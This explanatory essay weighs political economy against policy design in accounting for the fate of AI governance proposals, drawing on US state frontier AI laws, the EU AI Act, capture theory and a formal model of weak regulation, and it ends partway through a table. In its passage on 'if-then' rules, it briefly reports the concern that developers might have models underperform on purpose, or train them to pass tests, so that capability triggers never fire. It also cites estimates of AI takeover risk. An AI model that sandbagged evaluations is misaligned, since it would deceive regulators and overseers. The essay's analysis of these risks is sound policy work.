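# Political economy and policy design in the success of AI governance proposals

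## What counts as success, and what the two explanations say

AI governance proposals are bills, regulations and executive measures that would set rules for companies that build or use artificial intelligence. Most of them fail, and the people who study or promote them disagree about why. Some blame political economy, meaning the interests, resources, institutions and incentives that shape what governments adopt and enforce. Others blame policy design, meaning the content of the rule. The disagreement matters a good deal for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the proposals target the handful of companies that build these models.

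Pollsters regularly find that large majorities of Americans want government to regulate AI, and state lawmakers have responded. They introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Yet in July 2026 Illinois became only the third state to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Congress has passed nothing comparable.

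The passage rate of one in nine is less puzzling than it looks, because most bills on any subject die. "AI bills" is also a loose category. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek 2026), prepared for the Colorado legislature's staff, records that in 2026 that legislature alone passed measures on chatbots for minors and on AI in psychotherapy. The puzzle is why so few of the rules that pass apply to frontier developers, and why those few are mostly transparency laws. Such laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but let them release a model without government approval.

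### Telling politics from design

A reader can find every design feature of a law in its text. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) is a convenient specimen, in the amended version on the website of the New York State Senate:

- Coverage: anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.
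- Duties: large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it; all covered developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Enforcement: an office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- Money: the large developers pay the cost of administering the law, in shares.
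- Review: from 2028 the office reports every year and may recommend changes to the law.

The act's text does not show who lobbied against it, what the governor wanted, or whether any legislator feared losing a seat over it. Those are matters of political economy. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), credits the act with surviving "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". This is a claim about resources and interests, and a sponsor has an incentive to make it.

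Design refers to what a proposal's text contains, and political economy to the reasons it contains that and not something else. The two terms need not overlap, but a single clause can be evidence of both. For example, an exemption is part of a proposal's design even when a sponsor writes it to win a vote, which is a political reason.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended article has no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul's stated complaint was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in the words of a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But her opening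 offer was a near copy of California's SB 53, which had itself passed only after significant changes that powerful AI developers wanted, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The loss of the ban may well have been both a repair to the drafting and a concession to developers. Social scientists would call the design endogenous here, meaning that politics helped to produce it.

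Start dates raise the same difficulty. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but its safety-framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The extra year might be meant to give auditors time to learn the work, or it might have been a concession to win somebody's support, and the text is compatible with either. Design and political economy are easier to separate for agencies, where a clause that creates an office is design and the willingness of later governors and legislatures to staff it is political economy.

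Public opinion belongs to the political explanation, and it includes both support and salience. Support is what people tell a pollster who asks about a policy, and salience is the weight voters give an issue when they choose whom to back. A legislator can safely ignore a policy with 80% support if nobody chooses a candidate because of it. Salience may now be rising. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, and describes this as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. That seems right, but the finding combines AI with data centers, which voters may dislike because of the land and electricity they use, so it cannot show how many people voted over rules for frontier developers.

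### Four stages of success

"Success" also needs a definition, because a proposal can do well by one measure and badly by another. A proposal passes when a legislature and executive enact it. It stays in force if it takes effect and is not repealed, postponed, blocked in court or displaced by federal law. It is enforced if an agency checks compliance and acts against violations. It is effective if it reduces the harm it addresses.

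Colorado's 2024 AI Act passed the first stage but failed the second. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or borrowers, to guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while publicly asking legislators to revisit it. On May 14, 2026, before the act had taken effect, he signed a replacement that dropped its duty of care, risk-management programs and impact assessments, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The 2024 act would still count as a success in a tally of enacted laws, although we can't know whether Colorado would have enforced it or whether it would have reduced discrimination.

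Both explanations find some support here. The act's own sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, conceded to CBS News that "it was pretty aggressive", which sounds like an admission about design (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). As for politics, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court had temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, during a lawsuit whose plaintiffs included Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department.

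A rule's stringency, or how much it requires of the firms it covers, can make it succeed at some stages and fail at others. A weak rule may pass easily, stay on the books and draw full compliance while changing nothing. The extreme case is regulatory capture, where a rule or its enforcement serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Nearly all the evidence so far on frontier AI in the United States concerns the early stages, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

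### How a proposal becomes law

In an American state, a bill normally goes first to a committee, a small group of legislators who can amend it, send it on or let it die. If the committee sends it on, the whole chamber debates it and takes a floor vote. The other chamber then repeats the process, and if both pass the bill, the governor signs or vetoes it.

The replacement for Colorado's AI Act went through this process in two weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it entered the Senate on May 1, drew one "no" in four committee votes across the two chambers, and passed the Senate 34–1 on May 7 and the House 57–6 on May 9. Bills that move this fast have usually been negotiated beforehand, as this one was. A working group that the governor convened in autumn 2025 had already agreed on the framework. Floor votes therefore don't show the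 earlier bargaining, and they also leave out bills that committees reject before a floor vote. In the same session, by Vivek's account, Colorado legislators indefinitely postponed three bills to limit police access to personal data and two on data centers.

Governors can do more than sign or veto a bill. In 2024, Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the first major frontier AI safety bill to reach a governor, after what MultiState calls major lobbying campaigns by the tech industry. New York's governor can also negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that she agrees with legislative leaders and the sponsor after the legislature has passed a bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the RAISE Act was changed this way between June and December 2025.

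Bills in Congress follow the same basic route, with the president in the governor's place, but most face a large extra obstacle in the Senate, where 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end debate. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They will hold 56 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count, so they will still need Republican votes, and a Republican president can veto what passes.

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, originally came close to a ceiling because it would have barred new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that turns the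 clause into a floor. President Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress, with a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge their AI laws. But as Broadband Breakfast points out in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of the measures so far is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the president has no power to cancel state laws by himself.

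The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, drafts and proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each amend it and must agree on a common text. A regulation such as the AI Act then applies directly in every member state. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most other supervision.

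After a law passes, an agency has to enforce it. In New York, that agency is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It has opened a registration portal, and the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. It is unclear how strictly they will enforce the law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson would not say how the state would use its power against developers who fail to register.

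The main proposals stood as follows in December 2026.

| Proposal | Key date | Content | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Adopted 2024 | Bans some uses of AI; sets duties for high-risk uses and general-purpose models | In force since August 2024, applying in stages; main high-risk duties still to come |
| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | Signed May 2024 | Duties to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems | Replaced before taking effect; narrower law starts January 2027 |
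| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Safety protocols, shutdown capability and audits for the largest models | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
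| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Similar duties plus annual independent audits | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Federal moratorium | Senate vote July 2025 | Ten-year halt to state AI laws | Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act | Draft June 2026 | Three-year preemption of state laws on AI development | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | Federal rules for frontier developers, with preemption | Not enacted; Trahan is rewriting it |

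### Where the explanations part

Some people think politics decides whether a bill succeeds, through the balance of interests and the number of people able to block it, and that the bill's wording mostly reflects the result. Others emphasize design, and think narrow coverage, clear duties and a funded enforcer can make a proposal succeed where a cruder text would have failed. A third group thinks no one can weigh the two separately, because sponsors choose their wording with the votes already in mind.

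The two explanations make different predictions about which bills pass. Utah's HB 286 of 2026 used New York's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and, like California's SB 53, required a published safety plan and incident reports within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", and that the bill died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The opposite fates of such similar bills favor the political explanation. However, the match is imperfect because Utah's bill also required child protection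 plans for large chatbots, and one pair of states is weak evidence.

The two explanations also differ on lobbying and campaign money. If politics determines success, money should be able to stop even a well-drafted bill, but if design does, careful drafting should weaken the opposition or keep it from forming. The political explanation is that the federal law has stalled because it lacks a coalition, while the design explanation is that it lacks a text that treats state laws in a way both parties can accept. They also differ on whether a law like Colorado's falls after passage because its opponents never stopped fighting it or because it required things that firms and officials could not work out how to do.

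## The case that political economy decides

People who hold this view would tell a reformer who wants a stronger AI law to work on the balance of political forces before the draft, though they do not think the wording is irrelevant. Economists developed this reasoning in the 1960s and 1970s, and recent arguments about AI borrow heavily from it.

### Why five firms can beat 100 million people

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that the members of a large group will not voluntarily contribute to something they all want, even if they are rational and agree unanimously on the goal, because each of them benefits whether or not she contributes. Somebody has to force them to contribute, as unions do through compulsory membership, or offer them a separate reward. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to justify acting alone.

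Suppose a rule would cost five AI firms $20 million each and give 100 million people a benefit worth $5 each. The total cost is $100 million and the total benefit is $500 million, so by this accounting the rule is well worth having. Now suppose that $5 million of lobbying would cut the rule's chance of passing by 50 percentage points. That would save each firm an expected $10 million, so any one of the five would pay for all the lobbying even if the other four gave nothing.

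Spending the same $5 million in favor of the rule might raise its chance of passing by 50 percentage points. This would be worth $250 million to the public and would cost each person five cents. But one person's five cents is a hundred-millionth of the campaign, and the change it makes to the rule's chances is worth only about two and a half millionths of a cent to her. Neither she nor anyone else therefore has a financial reason to contribute.

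The firms have a milder version of the same problem. If a second $5 million would cut the rule's chances by only another 15 points, the five firms would gain $15 million together but only $3 million each. That is less than the $5 million cost, so none would pay without an agreement to share it. Olson expected small groups to do something for their common purpose, but usually less than the best amount, and their largest members tend to contribute more than their share. A trade association is one remedy, and five firms are much easier to organize than 100 million people.

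AI fits the example imperfectly. The benefit of a frontier safety rule is a lower chance of catastrophe, and someone who takes that risk seriously has far more than $5 at stake. Her contribution to a public campaign still makes almost no difference to the outcome, but her larger stake weakens a related argument, that people with small stakes won't bother to learn about a policy. Philanthropists also pay for much of the advocacy on AI safety, and one rich donor can fund advocacy for the public as one firm does for its industry. Olson warned in a footnote that his theory was "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic groups.

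### Regulation as something an industry acquires

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) asked what organized industries get from the state. He treated regulation as a good with a demand and a supply. As a rule, he wrote, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He expected most industries to prefer barriers to new competitors, limits on rival products, or help with fixing prices over cash, because cash attracts newcomers who want a share of it. Readers came to call this the theory of regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

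Stigler illustrates this with the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks and where the railroads' average haul was longer, which made trucks less of a threat to them. He also found looser limits where the roads were better, which is what a legislator who only wanted to protect the roads would have chosen. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. In a second test, he looked at which occupations obtained licensing laws and when, and conceded that the results were "not robust".

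A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry that wants something from it supplies both. A legislator who turns down ten large industries will face ten efforts to replace him, while most of the voters he protected will never notice. Stigler concluded that lecturing regulators about the public interest was pointless. He compared economists who denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring railroads to someone who criticizes a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought the only way to get a different commission was to change the political support for it and to reward commissioners for something other than their services to the carriers. A bill's drafter can do little about most of this, but how commissioners are rewarded is a matter of policy design.

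Sam Peltzman, a younger colleague, found the model too simple. He presented his alternative at a Chicago conference for Stigler's 65th birthday, according to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*. In Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, the politician picks the policy that maximizes his majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who gain from the policy. f is the net probability that a gainer supports the politician, and h is the net probability that a loser opposes him. Both depend on how much people stand to gain or lose, and the gainers can spend money to lower h.

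Suppose that leaving AI unregulated benefits 100,000 of a state's 10 million voters, through their jobs and shares, and that 60% of them would reward a governor for vetoing a bill to regulate it. If half a percent of the other 9.9 million would punish her for the veto, she gains 60,000 votes, loses 49,500 and should veto the bill. If one percent would punish her, she loses 99,000 and should sign it. The two cases differ only in how salient the issue is to those other voters, and a rise of half a percentage point in the share who would punish her is enough to change her decision.

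In the model, the politician keeps granting favors to the industry until the next one would lose him as much support as it wins. The industry therefore gets less than a perfectly run cartel would, and Peltzman concluded that regulators will not serve one interest exclusively. They may even tax some producers and subsidize some consumers. For AI, the model predicts laws that impose some requirements on developers, leave out those developers most dislike, and treat large and small developers differently. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fit this prediction, but most other theories of legislation predict similar laws.

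Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a later essay that defends a less absolute version of the capture theory, in which even rules that do good on balance can protect large firms. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs so much that established companies manage it far better than small innovators do, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business. But Stigler had noticed that politics often favors small firms too. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. The American frontier AI laws likewise spare smaller developers the heaviest duties. This seems to count against the theory, but if the theory can accommodate both barriers against small firms and favors to them, the thresholds in these laws can't do much to test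 it.

### Where frontier AI rules fall

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, and named the kind of politics he expected in each case.

| | Diffuse benefits | Concentrated benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Diffuse costs** | Majoritarian politics (old-age pensions) | Client politics (subsidies, protected markets) |
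| **Concentrated costs** | Entrepreneurial politics (pollution and safety rules) | Interest-group politics (unions against employers) |

A frontier safety law belongs with the pollution rules, because a handful of developers pay for it and everyone, including people outside the jurisdiction, gets a small share of the benefit. Other AI proposals belong elsewhere in the table. A federal law that only cancelled state duties on developers would be close to client politics, because developers would get the relief and any extra risk would fall on the public. Proposals to make developers pay publishers for training data set two organized industries against each other.

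The classification depends partly on whom people expect a rule to hurt. Opponents of safety rules say the rules would hurt everyone, through slower growth or a lost race with China. If voters accept this, the politics becomes more majoritarian, and supporters of the rules can no longer claim to speak for the public against a few companies. A rule's provisions can also change who has a stake in it. The annual audits in the Illinois act will create paid work for auditors, who will then have a concentrated interest in keeping the requirement.

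### Why waiting favors the industry

These theories take the strength of an industry as given. Callander (2024), in *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, considers an industry that is still growing. In his account, policymakers don't know at first what harm a new technology will do, and they learn mostly by watching people use it. But use also makes the industry grow, which gives it political power. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, the firms may be strong enough to stop it.

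A large market doesn't turn into political power automatically. Callander lists four things that let a group deliver votes:

- Numbers: how many voters work in the industry or in its supply chain.
- Message: how sympathetic the public is.
- Money.
- Coverage: whether the votes are in places that matter under the electoral rules.

Frontier developers have a great deal of money, but they employ relatively few people, many of them around San Francisco. Their political position would be stronger if more businesses came to depend on their products, or if data centers brought steady jobs to many districts. Money alone can still bring considerable influence. Callander cites the crypto industry as a warning, saying it became the largest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle.

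On this account, regulators who wait to learn about a technology's uncertain harms will have less power to regulate by the time they know what to regulate. But if they act early, nobody yet knows the right rule. To avoid this choice, Callander proposes settling early who will regulate and leaving the rules for later. A legislature could create an AI agency, or clearly assign AI to an existing one, before the industry is strong enough to object. He asks how different finance might look if Congress had created its consumer finance bureau before the industry's malpractice rather than after it.

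He also proposes keeping the sources of power separate. Regulation could stop the companies with the most money from also employing the most people and having the most popular products, in the hope that different parts of the industry would lobby against each other. Early leaders would resist, and he expects them to push for technical standards that suit their own methods, which would also pressure later entrants to copy those methods.

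Callander relies partly on the Senate filibuster to protect the agency from later attack, but the same 60-vote hurdle makes the agency hard to create. Although he thinks political power decides the outcome, both proposals are about how to write a statute, and he ends up recommending a design and urging legislators to adopt it soon.

If he is right, AI rules should become rarer or weaker as the industry grows. They have not become rarer so far, as three states have passed frontier laws since he wrote in November 2024. They may have become weaker, because none of the three laws requires the shutdown capability that California's SB 1047 would have required. However, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a failed bill is likely to be stricter than the ones that passed.

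### What policymakers believe and what they can gain

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French think tank CeSIA, puts more weight on belief than on money. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he sorts policymakers into four levels. At Level 0 a policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1 she is convinced AI threatens human survival, at Level 2 she pushes for action, and at Level 3 she keeps pushing even when it does her some harm or she has no allies. He counts 40 members of Congress (about 7%) who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or losing control of AI. He rates those discussions at Level 0 or 1 and puts roughly three members at Level 3.

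Segerie argues that good ideas are not in short supply, because known measures go unused. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could catch someone trying to assemble a pathogen, but screening is still not mandatory. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of the rated companies would score 59%. The gap between those two scores supports Segerie's argument. The remaining 41 points are harder to interpret, because they could reflect known measures that no rated company has adopted or measures that nobody has worked out yet.

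He also uses an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from about 45% with roughly today's effort to about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction and says a lot depends on how well the agreement is implemented. These numbers are one person's tentative guesses, but even if we accept them, the outcome doesn't depend on political will alone.

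Segerie thinks AI safety has put too many of its people into research and too few into advocacy. He cites a count by the Center for AI Policy, itself an advocacy group, of roughly 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. In 2023, industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission on AI as civil society did. Segerie discloses that he runs an organization that does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to "discount accordingly". The discount should be largest for his conclusion that an extra unit of effort does more good in advocacy than in research, and smaller for claims that anyone can check, such as the absence of a DNA screening mandate.

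This theory differs from Stigler's, although both put politics first. A few good meetings might change the vote of a legislator who has never heard the argument about catastrophic risk, but more meetings won't help much if she has heard it and fears what the industry will do to her at the next election. Segerie concentrates on belief, though he also allows for incentives by treating public pressure as a second, mostly independent route to action. If he is right, policymakers who become convinced will back stronger rules without waiting for new policy ideas, and laws will go unenforced where officials remain unconvinced. He says the EU's AI Act could produce no meaningful penalties even for plain violations. His view would be less plausible if many legislators accepted the risk in public and still voted against stronger rules, or if well-supported bills kept failing over problems in their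 text.

In February 2025, Anton Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* had already questioned the value of briefing politicians. Leicht agreed that briefings had worked in 2023, when politicians knew they didn't understand AI. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates and later founded a national AI safety institute and hosted the first AI safety summit. By 2025, politicians thought they understood AI, and their aides could look up which side an expert had taken over SB 1047. Leicht thought safety policy now lacked any way to make politicians care about it, and he named three missing levers.

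Leicht considered three ways that AI safety policy could pass. The first is vocal public support, which safety rules lacked because people approved of them in polls but gave them little priority. The second is a place in a party's platform, which would give the policy its turn when that party won. Leicht thought safety was associated with Democrats closely enough for Republicans to punish it, but too loosely for Democrats to enact it. The third is a deal in what he calls "Secret Congress", where both parties quietly pass measures that few people are watching. This works only if the measure requires little money and political capital, because otherwise somebody is tempted to turn it into a partisan fight. He thought most safety proposals required a lot of both, especially political capital.

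On his account, costly safety rules will fail until at least one lever works, while cheap ones may pass with little resistance. The state transparency laws are cheap compared with SB 1047, as he would expect, but New York's met considerable resistance if its sponsor is right about the millions spent on lobbying. Leicht also saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028, and he advised the movement to stay away from state fights because they would bring a backlash. The White House's attack on Utah's HB 286 looks a lot like that backlash, but a Republican wrote the bill, so the issue had not simply become a Democratic one. Public support may also no longer be as quiet as it was when he wrote, if the November 2026 exit poll is a fair guide.

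### How costly rules pass anyway

These arguments seem to predict less regulation than governments have imposed. If five firms can beat 100 million people, it is hard to see how governments ever imposed expensive rules on carmakers, drug companies or banks. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the 1971 article, the first being that its author "overclaims". Richard Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence for it.

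Stigler conceded that some rules are "undeniably onerous" for the industries they cover, and gave the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards as an example. He called such rules exceptional and said that the same theory could explain them. In his account, when an industry loses, it is usually because another organized interest beats it, as the railroads beat the truckers. That explanation doesn't work well for car safety, where crash victims had no organization to match General Motors.

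Wilson's better answer was that diffuse interests win when a political entrepreneur takes up their cause. This is a politician, official or campaigner who works on behalf of people who haven't organized, in return for votes, fame or satisfaction. In the five-firm example, she takes on the campaign that none of the 100 million people would take on themselves. A scandal or crisis makes her work much easier, because news coverage informs the public for her and puts the industry on the defensive.

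The American drug law of 1962 shows how this can happen. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble when newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely abroad, had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed a strengthened bill within months. It required companies to prove that new drugs work, part of the burden Peltzman later said falls hardest on small innovators. The scandal that preceded federal safety standards for cars came from the industry's response to a critic. After Ralph Nader published a book on unsafe cars in 1965, General Motors had private detectives investigate him, and the company's president had to apologize before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Congress passed the standards that year.

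This explanation saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because almost every law has a sponsor and a search will usually turn up a bad event that came before it. To predict anything, the explanation has to specify when costly rules will pass and what happens to them afterward. A reasonable version is that they pass soon after a harm the public can see and understand, and weaken later because the public's attention moves on while the firms keep their lobbyists.

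AI may be a hard case even for this version. Leicht points out that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly", so the first serious accident might be a catastrophe, with no medium-sized disaster to learn from beforehand. Smaller incidents can make it possible to pass a law, but they may draw attention to the wrong thing. Segerie says that Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, briefly drew policymakers' attention, but they kept worrying about what he considers the wrong risks.

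Kefauver also had a bill ready when the thalidomide story broke. Without one, Congress might have held hearings and done nothing more, or passed a hasty law. Wilson's account explains why the opportunity arose, but not how much the result depended on the three years of work on the bill.

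## The case that policy design decides

People who put design first would say that those three years of work mattered a great deal. A crisis gives legislators a reason to act, but they still need to know what to require. By 1962 doctors and statisticians knew how to run a controlled trial, so Congress could realistically require drug companies to prove that their products worked. Nobody has an equally accepted way to prove that a frontier AI model is safe. If this view is right, even a legislature eager to regulate frontier AI would struggle to do it well, and reformers should spend the years between crises drafting legislation, developing testing methods and building up the agency that will have to use them.

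### Rules that nobody yet knows how to write

Drafters of a frontier AI law must decide whom it covers, what a safety test must show, and who is competent to check. Reasonable answers to all three questions have gone out of date within a year or two.

Most laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, because developers know that number. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. But developers have since learned to improve a finished model's answers by having it compute for longer on each question, and that computing doesn't count toward the training total. Thresholds in dollars can also become outdated. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of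 the bill's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They call the threshold more or less obsolete from that point, which seems a little strong, since it would presumably still have covered the most expensive American models.

Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, which earlier versions of SB 1047 came closer to doing. They think the dollar threshold was probably there to reassure startups. If so, the clause that became outdated fastest was also meant to win support.

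Testing is harder. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical research of the time. The AI Act required developers to evaluate their riskiest models with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, but for many risks no evaluation existed, and researchers disagreed about how far to trust the existing ones. Governments also had no way to verify whether someone was training a large model.

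A drafter in 2026 has more to refer to than one in 2024 did. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now test some models before release, occasionally together, and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work. The EU's Code of Practice tells developers what to put in their safety documents, and its AI Office has asked outside organizations to build the evaluations it needs for enforcement. However, a test that gives regulators useful information may not be good enough for them to use in deciding whether a company may release a product.

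That gap causes trouble for "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a model reaches a specified capability. In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht objects that the trigger will be either vague, such as the judgment of an expert panel, or so specific that developers can manipulate it. They might train a model to pass the test, or get it to underperform on purpose so the rule never applies. In *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, he had already worried that people would misinterpret evaluations and that evaluations would make inaction seem normal.

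Auditors face a version of the same problem. Winter and Bullock want them to check whether a company follows its safety plan and whether the plan is any good. Any competent auditor can probably learn to check compliance, but judging the plan takes someone who could have written it. Most such people work for the developers, whose pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who learned to test chatbots in 2023 would have had to learn much more to test agents that work unsupervised for hours.

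Leicht thinks the EU's experience shows how hard it is to design policy that keeps up with AI. The AI Act's drafters first aimed at deployed systems, such as software for screening job applicants. General-purpose models then became the main concern, so the drafters added compute thresholds and duties to meet before release. Developers next moved toward using more compute when models run and updating them often, which made those additions confusing, and the Code of Practice had to adjust them. Leicht doubts that anyone can predict such shifts. The same chips serve many kinds of AI, so knowing who owns them reveals little about how they will be used, and data on jobs or growth may arrive too late. He writes that if the US government asked him for an ideal policy beyond modest first steps, he could not give a very strong answer.

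Leicht also thinks the shortage of designs weakens political support for the cause. A legislator who wants to make AI her issue needs a solution to campaign on, and she would sound awkward telling voters that AI is the riskiest technology ever and then proposing some reporting requirements. Better proposals might therefore create some of the political will that Segerie finds missing. Leicht reports that readers objected, and he concedes that modest demands suit many lukewarm supporters, but his argument is about the few who would champion a bill.

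Some people who work on AI governance attribute the shortage to a missing feedback loop. Policymakers have no regular way to tell technical researchers what they need, so researchers choose their own problems and the work a law depends on may never get done. Nuclear arms control had such a loop. In 1960, two years into talks on a test ban, the United States expanded a research program on detecting underground explosions. The resulting seismology made the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 verifiable. But the US Senate rejected that treaty in 1999 and it has never entered into force, so the example also shows that a technical solution can achieve little without political support. Someone who thinks political will is the bottleneck could add that officials can commission research when they care enough, as the AI Office did.

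Policy design could also explain why the American frontier laws are mostly transparency laws, since legislators can require a company to publish its safety plan without knowing what a good plan contains. The political explanation is that such laws place little burden on developers. Both explanations predict the same laws, so their passage isn't evidence for one over the other. If testing became reliable and legislators still declined to require models to pass, that would favor the political explanation.

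Britain's government came to office in 2024 promising to regulate frontier AI and had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) described its record. The paper doesn't attribute the delay to drafting, although Britain might look like a country that had the political will but no workable text. The paper also proposes its own design, a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development.

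### When a weak rule lowers safety

A bad rule can be worse than no rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, demonstrate this with a formal model of two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and events happen in this order:

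1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for either firm or both.
2. The firms agree on how to split the revenue. The generalist's share is d.
3. The generalist builds the system to safety level g, at a cost of g².
4. The specialist raises it to a final level s, at a cost of (s − g)².
5. Customers pay s for the product, so a safer product earns more.

Each firm wants the largest profit it can get:

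Generalist's profit = d × s − g²

Specialist's profit = (1 − d) × s − (s − g)²

Either firm can also walk away, and then both earn nothing.

Suppose they split the revenue equally and there is no floor. The specialist adds safety until adding a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue, which happens after it has added 0.25. The generalist builds to 0.25 for the same reason. The product's total safety is 0.50, and each firm earns about 0.188.

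Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. This makes the product less safe, even though it is already above the floor, because the generalist can now invest nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist provide all the safety. The specialist would pay 0.49², or about 0.240, to comply and would collect 0.245 in revenue, so it is still slightly better off than if it walked away. The generalist loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so it stops investing, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

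The same formulas give the results for other floors, again with an equal split:

| Floor | Generalist builds to | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
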